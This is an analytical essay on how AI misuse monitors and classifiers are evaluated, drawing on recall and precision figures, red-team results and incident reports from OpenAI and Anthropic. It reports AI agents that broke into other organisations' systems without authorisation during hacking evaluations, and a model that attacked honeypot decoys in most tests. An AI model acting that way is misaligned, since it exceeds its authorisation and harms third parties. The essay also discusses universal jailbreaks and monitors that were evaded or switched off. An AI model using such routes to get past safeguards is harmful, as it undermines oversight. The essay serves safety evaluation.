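Having a powerful model read every conversation on a large AI service would be expensive, so developers screen the traffic in stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes one such arrangement. (A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safeguards that the developer publishes at release.) ChatGPT agent can browse the web and run code for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as able to help a novice create a biological weapon, and built several layers of protection:

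- OpenAI trained the model itself to refuse dangerous requests.
- A fast topic classifier reads all traffic and escalates anything related to biology.
- A slower reasoning monitor, which is also a language model, reads what the classifier escalates and blocks content that falls into a dangerous category.
- Automated systems and human experts review accounts for signs of misuse. They can ban a user and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

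The classifier and the monitor check the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers, so they have several chances to flag the same conversation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, which starts with a "probe", a simple formula applied to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). The probe checks for signs of harm rather than for a topic, and it adds almost no computation because the model produces the activations anyway. During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In 2026 OpenAI added classifiers that also read activations. They can pause an answer partway through while another check assesses whether it is harmful.

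Anthropic's layered system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design that ran one large classifier on every exchange. However, the large classifier never checks the 94.5% of exchanges that the first-stage probe lets through, so it can't catch any misuse among them. The probe therefore needs very high recall. Its precision can be low, because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing power but doesn't refuse anyone.

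### The recall figures for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI tested the topic classifier and the reasoning monitor separately, on different kinds of cases. Some of the cases used to test the monitor were jailbreaks, attempts to get a prohibited answer by evading the safeguards.

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as positive | Anything related to biology | Biology content that could give real help toward a weapon |
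| Test cases | A sample resembling production traffic | Hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version missed |
| Source of the labels | Synthetic | Biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

The 96% recall is partly a design choice, since OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to give at least 95%. The "synthetic" labels presumably came from another model. If that model and the classifier both missed a disguised conversation about biology, the test counted it as correctly passed.

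OpenAI deliberately made the monitor's test hard by including known misses and borderline cases. This is good practice, and it probably makes recall lower than it would be for more obvious misuse. But OpenAI could include only the misses it had found, so the 83.8% recall might still overstate how well the monitor catches kinds of misuse that nobody has noticed. The precision figure is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't say what share of the cases were positive. If half were, the monitor flagged about 46% of the acceptable cases.

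OpenAI also gives no case counts or confidence intervals. A recall of 83.8% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75% to 91% if the test had 100 positives, and 81% to 86% if it had 1,000.

### Why the two recalls can't be multiplied

Dangerous content has to get past both stages, so it is tempting to multiply 96.0% by 83.8% and report an overall recall of 80%. The correct calculation has the same form but different inputs:

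overall recall = share of dangerous conversations that the classifier escalates × share of those escalated that the monitor blocks

OpenAI tested how well the classifier recognises biology, and most conversations about biology are presumably harmless. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 biology conversations are dangerous. With a recall of 96%, the classifier misses 4,000 of the 100,000, including about 4 of the dangerous ones if those are typical. But it could miss all 100 if people with dangerous aims disguise the subject, or none if nobody does, and its recall for biology would still be 96%.

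The monitor's figure comes from a hard test set, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the topic classifier had escalated those cases. If the same disguises tend to get past both the classifier and the monitor, the monitor will do better on the content that reaches it than on dangerous content in general. Repeated checks during a conversation also raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

The same caution applies to the model's own refusals. Without help from the monitors, ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9% of a set of challenging prompts from biosafety experts. The monitors have to catch the other 12.1%, and requests that get past the model's training may well be harder than average for the monitors too.

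### The two-day trial of account enforcement

OpenAI also tested whether account review would catch red-teamers, people it had paid to test ChatGPT agent's safeguards by trying to misuse it. For two days it sent their traffic through the normal enforcement process. Every red-teamer active during that time ended up in the queue for human review, and staff banned all of their accounts.

This planted-case test covered the whole process, including the human reviewers, so it was more realistic in that respect than a test of the classifier alone. But OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts it involved. Its expert biology red team had 16 members. If all 16 were active and nobody else was, the miss rate could be as high as 17%, based on the zero-miss bound from the certification tests.

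The accounts were probably also easy to catch, since red-teamers make many dangerous requests in a short time. Someone who spread a few requests over several months or several accounts would leave less evidence. OpenAI expects that a real attacker would need to keep probing for weeks or months. That would give reviewers more time, but it also makes two days of concentrated attacks a poor imitation of a real attack. The published result includes no ordinary accounts, so it doesn't show how often reviewers ban innocent users. It also doesn't show whether the reviewers knew about the test.

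### Recall in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, improves on the earlier card by giving recall for the classifier and the monitor working together. It covers cybersecurity as well as biology:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Recall on the model's output | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall recall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
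| Overall recall if the two checks missed cases independently | 98.7% | 94.9% |

The last row is calculated from the first two. The calculation assumes that OpenAI counts a case as caught overall if the system flags either the prompt or the output, which seems likely because the overall figures are higher than both the prompt and output figures.

The independence assumption fails badly in the cybersecurity column. The check on prompts caught 75% of all cases, but only about 4% of those the check on outputs missed. In biology, the prompt check caught about half of the output check's misses. A second check adds little when it misses the same cases as the first. OpenAI tries to prevent one form of this overlap by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers.

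Recall may be lower for cybersecurity partly because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things, such as help finding a flaw in a program, which makes it hard to tell which requests are dangerous. Another reason may be that OpenAI's monitoring in this area is newer. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for a high level of cybersecurity capability.

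The test set for GPT-5.6 combined three sources: borderline or possibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI wanted to cover but had not seen in use. Subject experts and OpenAI employees checked the cases. The investigators' conversations had presumably attracted someone's attention already, so they may leave out misuse that both the monitors and the investigators overlook. OpenAI reports only combined recall, though separate figures for each source would help readers judge this. Readers also can't compare the biology figure with the 83.8% from 2025, which came from different cases and covered only the reasoning monitor.

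The GPT-5.6 card again has no case counts or intervals for the monitors' recall, and this time it has no precision or false alarm rate either. OpenAI says that its safeguards for the largest GPT-5.6 model block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models, and admits that they can hinder harmless users. The increase could reflect better recall, more false alarms, more attempted misuse or a mixture of these.

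In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described monitors of the same design and a test set from the same three sources. The stakes are higher for Astra, the first model OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The card gives 95% confidence intervals for how often the model itself refuses a fixed set of jailbreaks. Intervals for the monitors' recall would be just as easy to calculate.

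### What hours of attack can show

Attackers who fail to get past a monitor can try something else, which a fixed test set doesn't capture. Developers therefore also report how long people spent attacking the system and what they found. Developers worry most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different prohibited requests, because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each question.

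Sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates and experience of earlier tests sent OpenAI 179 submissions on ChatGPT agent, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found seven universal attacks over four rounds. OpenAI says it fixed all seven, and that it either fixed the problems in the 16 submissions or decided the content was allowed.

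Anthropic has published a more systematic comparison. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five questions that were at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. They tested four systems:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production traffic |
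|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier on all traffic | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues recommend using the system with the probe. They estimate from activity logs that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on it. The red-teamers found one attack that counted as a high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

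The vulnerability rate's denominator includes every attempt, even repeated attempts at the same idea and those the model would have refused anyway, so it is not a miss rate. The newest system has the lowest rate, but the comparison is based on one success against 13. Even if each attempt is treated as independent, a system no harder to break than the previous generation would do at least this well about 15% of the time.

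The hours are easier to interpret. By the same zero-miss reasoning, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours is compatible with a true rate of up to one in about 580 hours. Ten people working full time would reach 580 hours in about a week and a half. This estimate is rough because attackers learn as they go.

A test result also applies only to attackers like those in the test. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers, despite 569,000 attempts. Red-teamers with more expertise, working outside the programme, did find some, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

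UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6 is a stronger warning. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing that OpenAI reports, often within hours. An outsider would probably need longer, because UK AISI could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before release, but UK AISI expects that more testing would uncover similar ones. The monitors for this family of models had an overall recall of 80.6% for cybersecurity, but if someone finds a universal jailbreak, they may miss most of that person's requests until OpenAI notices.

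OpenAI also uses computers to search for attacks. For GPT-5.6, it used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. With the initial safeguards on, the best attack it found completed 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack completed none. This is good evidence that the fix worked against that attack, but weaker evidence that it works against others. For Astra, OpenAI reports 200,000 hours for one measured part of the search, which also found new jailbreaks that needed fixing. The search for Astra was not necessarily less thorough, because the figure leaves out some of the work and OpenAI says its newer methods achieve more with the same computing power.

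### What a refusal rate shows

Anthropic measured its 0.05% refusal rate in a "shadow deployment", in which a new system processes real traffic without its decisions reaching users. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the system with the probe would have refused about one query in 2,000. Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper reports it as a share of all queries.

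The difference hardly matters for ordinary users. If misuse is rare, the false alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, even if every refusal was a mistake. This is useful evidence from real traffic that the system seldom refuses legitimate requests.

It doesn't help with recall, however. Like any count of flags, it leaves out the dangerous queries that the system let through.

Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop from its original classifiers, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The drop from the previous-generation system in the table is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly fewer queries than the final one, but Cunningham and colleagues chose the final system for its balance of robustness, cost and refusals. That seems reasonable given how little the refusal rates differ.

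### How the choice of test cases changes the result

Research on related detectors shows how much the make-up of a test set can matter. Two 2026 papers examine programs that protect AI agents from instructions that outsiders hide in material the agents read. Detecting these instructions is a different problem from detecting users who ask for prohibited help, but the testing difficulties are much the same.

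Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited a system that they had built themselves. About 66% of their 5,000 test texts consisted of another text placed inside one of five standard templates. The template alone was enough to tell whether a text was an attack. When they compared the same texts with and without a template, the results were very different:

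| | Without a template | With a template |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86.0% | 98.0% |
| False alarm rate | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Precision if 2% of texts are attacks | 8% | 38% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. A buyer who saw only the results for templated texts would expect the detector to perform far better than it does. The problem resembles the case of the dogs that learned to use medical test strips as a clue. The developers created it by accident while expanding their test set.

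Evaluators of layered systems can also choose what counts as a flag. The system that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, the false alarm rate was 11.7% if referrals counted as flags and 1.5% if only blocks did. That configuration referred 68.5% of the test texts to a person, and few organisations could review that many. In an early version of their paper, the two researchers also reported one component's results as those of the whole system, a mistake they later corrected.

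If a developer's training and test cases both come from language models, a monitor could score well by recognising the models' style. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam from one to ten real examples. Adding an equal number of examples written by a language model improved the results about as much as doubling the real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the language model's style. The experiments don't show whether this happens with misuse monitors, but the possibility is a good reason to report recall on synthetic and real cases separately.

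Mistakes in the labels matter too, especially when a test finds no misses. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* adjusts for them by dividing the usual sample size by the reviewer's recall, the share of problems the reviewer catches. To rule out a problem in more than 5% of records, a perfect reviewer would need to read about 60 without finding one. A person who catches 80% of problems would need to read 75, and an automated scanner that detects half would need 120.

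The rarity of attacks has the largest effect on precision. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations of programs that search an agent's activity for signs of an attack. In test sets that contained both attacked and normal sessions, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the cases. None of the evaluations tried different shares. When they tested one detector of their own, its precision was only 7.6% at an attack rate of 2%, although its AUC was a respectable 0.88. The same error rates give very different precision at other attack rates:

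| Share of sessions attacked | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 2% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 3.9% |

Even with the share of harmful sessions fixed at 2%, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions looked suspicious. To predict precision in use, a developer therefore needs to test on realistic harmless sessions as well as a realistic share of harmful ones.

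Abbasi and colleagues then trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another. None ranked the second benchmark's sessions better than chance, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of these designs had scored 0.996 when trained and tested within the second benchmark, so that benchmark did contain detectable signs of attacks. A language model that they hadn't trained on either benchmark reached an AUC of 0.93. But with a freely available model and the published alert rule, this approach would have a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate, or about nine false alerts for every correct one.

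## What the record of AI misuse monitors in use shows

Once a monitor is running on a public service, its developer no longer has labelled test cases and learns about misuse mainly from the accounts the monitor catches. Anthropic and OpenAI publish a good deal about those accounts, but none of the figures below estimates how much misuse their monitors miss. The best evidence about misses comes from cases that surfaced later, often because a victim or another company noticed them. In some of these cases, no monitor seems to have been checking the activity.

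### What developers count

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The earlier totals come from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions of the same page. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
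| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold in six months. More users, more misuse, better detection and stricter enforcement could all have contributed, and the ban counts don't show how much each did. The counts also include more than misuse, since Anthropic can ban people for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude in countries where it isn't available. Calculating recall would also require the number of accounts that broke the rules and stayed open.

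The 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned on appeal were about 0.4% of all bans in that half-year, so at least that share were false alarms. If bans of users who didn't appeal were mistaken as often as bans of users who did, there would be about 1.2 million false alarms in total. The true number is probably much lower, because people who know why they lost their accounts have less reason to appeal. Still, the success rate of appeals more than tripled while bans were rising, so the newer bans may well be less accurate.

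One set of Anthropic's figures does show some misses. In the first half of 2026 the company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse. Hash matching, which compares uploads with a database of known images, produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for images not in the database produced 2,018. In August 2025 Anthropic mentioned only hash matching, which would presumably have missed the material in those 2,018 reports. Hash matching produced about 86% of the two methods' combined reports, but its true recall is lower if both methods miss some images.

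Both companies also publish case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian campaign to promote a supposed think tank in Israel.

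Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from spying on Ukrainian officials to fake dating apps. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The cases can help other developers recognise similar operations, but they can't show which kinds of misuse are common.

Percentages in these reports usually describe the accounts that a developer caught. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The analysis found that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware. If Anthropic's monitors detect malware more easily than other kinds of attack preparation, the share among all attackers is lower.

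| Published figure | Denominator | Information about misses |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4 million banned accounts | None | None |
| 42,000 overturned bans | 398,000 appeals | None; covers only contested false alarms |
| 2,018 reports from the new-image classifier | 15,079 reports | Some of what hash matching misses |
| Over 40 disrupted networks | None | None |
| 67.3% wrote malware | 832 banned accounts | None |
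| 0.05% of queries refused in Anthropic's shadow deployment | One month's queries | None |

These counts also use different units. OpenAI counts networks, Anthropic counts accounts, and the pre-release recall figures are for prompts and outputs. The unit matters in cases like the Russian operation that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it. Whether such a report counts as misuse depends on who wrote it and why. A monitor could fail to flag hundreds of these messages and still be credited with detecting the network if investigators eventually banned the accounts.

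A block rate has a denominator, but a change in it is still hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a retrained classifier that triggers on many fewer harmless biology requests. This should lower the block rate, but so would missing more dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, which is the right check, since nobody could tell this from the block rate alone.

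User reports are unlikely to reveal the misuse that automated detectors miss. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of automated detection and user reports. Anyone who sees a harmful post on a social network can report it, but a person misusing a chatbot is usually the only one who sees the conversation.

### Misuse and break-ins that surfaced later

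A developer's own monitoring can catch an operation after it has already done harm. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying campaign by a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to the Chinese state. Anthropic says it spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. The monitoring succeeded, but apparently late, since organisations had already been affected. Anthropic developed better classifiers afterwards, which suggests that the old ones had missed some of the activity.

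Companies learned of other cases from outsiders. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the company began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports on a case in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's assessment of the dangers of its own models. A few contractors had obtained an API key (a code that gives software access to a model) and used Anthropic's models for work outside their assignments. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. The access had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models.

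In two further cases, the developers' own agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Nobody was misusing the model, and the agents were acting without authorisation, so monitors for user misuse may not have been the main safeguard.

| Case | Who acted | When it happened | When it came to light | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 spying campaign | Users | Under way by mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic |
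| Criminals using a stolen API key | Users | About three weeks, in late 2025 or 2026 | By August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Cambodian scam network | Users | 2026 or earlier | Before 31 July 2026 | WhatsApp, which alerted OpenAI |
| Contractors' API key | Contractors | Several weeks up to April 2026 | April 2026 | Source of an outside tip |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
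| Intrusions during Anthropic's evaluations | Anthropic's agents | From April 2026 | From 23 July 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |

The dates for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Anthropic's case took much longer to surface. The earliest incident went undetected for about three months, according to a follow-up letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar's office complains in the letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

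*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model had unintended access to the internet. Three of the runs involved real intrusions. Occasional spot checks would probably not have caught these three. If Anthropic had checked a random 0.2% of the runs at the time, the sample would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, Anthropic would have had to check about 89,000 runs. Sampling can estimate how common a problem is, but it is a poor way to catch a handful of serious incidents.

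This is one of the few late discoveries with a known total, so it gives a rate of three in 141,006, or about one in 47,000. That rate is a minimum, because the review could have missed other intrusions. It comes from agents that Anthropic had told to practise hacking, so it can't be applied to customers using Claude for ordinary work.

### Why the cases don't give a miss rate

These cases show that serious misuse and unauthorised acts can go unnoticed for weeks or months, and that leads from other companies, tips, victims and retrospective reviews can expose them. They don't show how often this happens. Five discoveries imply about 50 misses if one missed case in ten eventually surfaces, but about 5,000 if only one in a thousand does. The share that surfaces is unknown and probably differs greatly between kinds of misuse. A hacked company may notice the attack, but when someone quietly gets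 help with a dangerous experiment, there is no victim to complain until much later, if ever.

The delays in the table are misleading for the same reason. They come only from cases that someone discovered, so they leave out any operation that is still running.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that people misusing AI seldom stay on one platform and sometimes use several companies' models. Each developer therefore sees only part of an operation, which makes leads from other companies especially valuable. OpenAI could also use these leads to estimate recall with the capture–recapture method, if it recorded how many of the accounts WhatsApp referred had already triggered a flag. The estimate would probably be too low, since WhatsApp has less reason to refer accounts that OpenAI has already shut down.

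When a monitor misses activity, it matters whether the monitor passed the activity or never saw it. Anthropic's contractor platforms are the clearest example of activity going unseen. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through these platforms, where about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting responsible also switched off logging, so nobody could have found flagged conversations later without searching the raw transcripts.

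Planting one obvious misuse request on the contractor platforms would have exposed the gap on the first day. Better classifiers or higher recall in a pre-release test wouldn't have helped, because the monitor wasn't running there, and a monitor that isn't running produces the same log as one that finds no misuse. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about, and it raised its estimate of the February 2026 risk from "very low" to "low". That seems reasonable, given that the assessment had left out an entire part of the service.

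### Testing a monitor on an incident that already happened

OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, based on retrospective testing, it believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It doesn't describe the test. Presumably OpenAI either ran the safeguards on the recorded activity or recreated the conditions with the safeguards switched on.

If the test was sound, it supports the conclusion that the safeguards could recognise this kind of attack, and that the problem was that they weren't protecting the evaluation where it took place. OpenAI should then look first at where its monitors run, and only afterwards at how well they detect attacks. The result is more convincing if the safeguards tested were the ones in use in July, because a classifier that engineers had improved after studying the attack would be expected to catch it.

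One incident is almost no evidence of a detector's recall. By the formula for certification tests, a detector that catches the only positive in a test could still miss 95% of positives like it. The number of agents involved in the incident adds little evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They were working together on the same target, so their actions are closer to one trial than to 700.

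The number of agents may even have made the attack easier to stop. If a monitor had only a 1% chance of flagging each agent, independently of the others, it would have had a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of the 700. One flag could have been enough for someone to shut down the rest. The same monitor would miss an agent acting alone 99% of the time. OpenAI's statement could therefore be correct even if its safeguards were bad at catching smaller incidents.

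Replaying a log can show when the safeguards would first have intervened, but not what the agents would have done next. They might have given up or tried something that the safeguards didn't detect. A live recreation would be better evidence of this. Either kind of test also needs ordinary evaluation runs for comparison, because safeguards that blocked every agent would have prevented the incident too.

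OpenAI already has a test that could provide a proper estimate of its monitors' recall. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation and added "honeypots", decoy targets that reveal whether a model will attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. In tests without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys 56% of the time, while Astra never did. These figures describe the models' behaviour, not the monitors' recall, but each attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol is a known case that a monitor should have flagged. OpenAI says the safeguards were in "observation-only mode", which suggests that they could record flags without blocking anything. The company could therefore report the share of attempts they flagged, along with the number of tests and the false alarm rate. That would be more informative than the claim about the Hugging Face attack, although it would still apply only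 to similar attacks.

### Looking at traffic without waiting for a flag

Another way to find misses is to examine traffic whether or not a monitor flagged it. In 2024 Anthropic researchers described Clio, a system that did this without people reading individual conversations. A language model summarised each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then grouped similar summaries, and the model wrote a description of each group for analysts.

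The researchers compared Clio's groups of conversations with the results of Anthropic's enforcement classifiers. The two often agreed, but Clio found some violations that the classifiers had missed. It also revealed false alarms, such as flags on job seekers who had uploaded their own CVs. Clio was independent of the classifiers in one important way, because it also included conversations they hadn't flagged.

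Clio was better suited to finding kinds of mistakes than to measuring recall. To protect privacy, it left out very small groups, where the rarest and most dangerous misuse would be. It also relied on a language model's summaries, and a request that fooled a classifier could also fool the summariser.

Outside researchers have since studied Claude's traffic with a tool called Anthropic Insights, which also sorts conversations into groups. Anthropic says some of the results revealed violations of its policies. It published most of these, withholding only descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. Letting outsiders choose the questions is an improvement, because they may look for things the company hasn't thought of. To learn what its monitors missed, though, Anthropic would have to check which of the violating conversations they had already flagged.

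The review of the contractor platforms was more thorough. Anthropic had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. According to The Next Web, it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the transcripts | Flagged as high risk | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
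| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a few conversations that could have both harmless and harmful uses. This is fairly good evidence that the gap did not lead to much obvious misuse, but the evidence is weaker for the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic itself says a dangerous person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person would have been hard to tell apart from colleagues whose job was to write dangerous requests. The staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts and all 30 were clean, but that is compatible with as many as 34 concerning ones among the other 348, so those would have been worth reading too.

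The review also doesn't establish how many dangerous conversations Claude Sonnet 5 missed. The Next Web doesn't mention anyone reading transcripts the model hadn't flagged or testing its recall on planted examples, either of which would have helped estimate that number.

### Estimating very rare violations

Random sampling requires a very large sample when violations are rare. To estimate a violation rate with a typical error of 10%, an auditor needs to find about 100 violations. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a violation, the auditor has to review about 10 million conversations to find that many.

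In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of cases needed to measure rare events, using a technique that engineers use to estimate the chance that a structure will fail. They score each conversation by how closely its representation inside a safety model resembles known violations. They keep the top tenth, generate new cases that score at least as high, and keep the top tenth of those. Each round reaches events about ten times rarer, so five rounds reach events as rare as one in 100,000. At 20,000 cases per round, this takes about 100,000 cases instead of 10 million.

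In tests on a simulated population of users, some of whom were trying to jailbreak a model, the method's estimates differed from reference values by an average of 2.6%. This figure overstates the method's precision because the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The tests covered only populations in which at least one user in a thousand was hostile. Developers don't know what share of their real users is hostile, or how closely real attackers resemble the simulated ones.

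High-scoring conversations aren't all violations, and some violations get low scores, so Wang and colleagues correct the result:

rate of violations = share of conversations above the threshold × precision ÷ recall

The two corrections come from labelled examples, which must be typical of the traffic in question. In the 10,000-case example, the formula gives a prevalence of 4% if recall is 75%, but 30% if recall is 10%. A developer who knows a monitor's recall on real traffic can use the formula to estimate how much misuse there is. But if recall was measured on a test set that leaves out the misuse nobody has noticed, the estimate will leave it out too.

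## Applying the standards to an AI misuse monitor

American legal scholars have asked whether the rules for drug dogs could also govern programs that pick out suspicious people. The comparison is fairly helpful for false alarms but much less so for misses, which matter most to anyone relying on a misuse monitor to make a model safe.

### Suspicion algorithms and drug dogs

*Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment*, a 2014 note in the Harvard Law Review, considers programs that search government databases for signs of crime. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but the US Supreme Court has held that a dog's sniff of luggage, or of a car that police have lawfully stopped, doesn't count as one. The note draws four conditions from the Court's dog cases and argues that a program could meet them too:

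- it analyses only information that the government obtained legally
- it recognises only illegal activity
- no human sees private information until the program has established probable cause
- it has a low false positive rate

A drug-sniffing dog may smell all sorts of private things in a suitcase, but it responds only to drugs. Similarly, a program could process someone's purchases and phone records and report nothing unless they indicated a crime.

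The note also describes two weaknesses in the comparison. Unlike a dog, a program might have to work out someone's sexual orientation or political group to reach its answer. A false alarm could also expose far more of a person's life than a car search would. The note leaves open how low the false positive rate must be, but suggests that courts might accept a higher one for terrorism than for illegal film downloads.

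Rich (2016), in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, finds existing legal doctrine inadequate for automated suspicion algorithms. These programs decide when known facts add up to reasonable suspicion or probable cause, which only humans used to do. A judge can ask how often the odour indicated by a dog's alert leads to drugs, but a program that combines hundreds of innocent facts into a suspicion is harder to question. Rich proposes ways outside the courts to keep these programs accurate and effective.

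The Fourth Amendment doesn't normally apply to a private company that monitors its own service, but misuse monitors would fail at least two of the note's conditions. They flag whatever breaks the company's rules, including much that is legal. Staff also read flagged conversations long before anyone has probable cause. A random audit is more intrusive because people must read conversations that the monitor didn't flag. The condition that protects privacy in the dog cases would therefore rule out the most direct way to count misses.

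None of the four conditions concerns misses, although someone who misuses an AI model can harm people who have never used it.

### How monitors differ from dogs

A user of an AI service can try hundreds of wordings, see which ones work and publish the best. Drug smugglers can improve their wrapping, but they seldom get to test it on a detector dog. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, warn that safeguards can become less effective after release because many more people are looking for jailbreaks and sharing them. A monitor's recall can therefore fall even if its developer doesn't change it.

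Developers often change their systems. Aldo's certificate lasted a year, while the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. A new version could be better at detecting one kind of misuse and worse at detecting another. A monitor should therefore be retested after a change, just as a dog team should be retested when its handler changes, but yearly tests would be much too infrequent. Each major update needs at least a short test that includes some cases the developer has never used for training, because otherwise the score will rise as the monitor learns the test cases.

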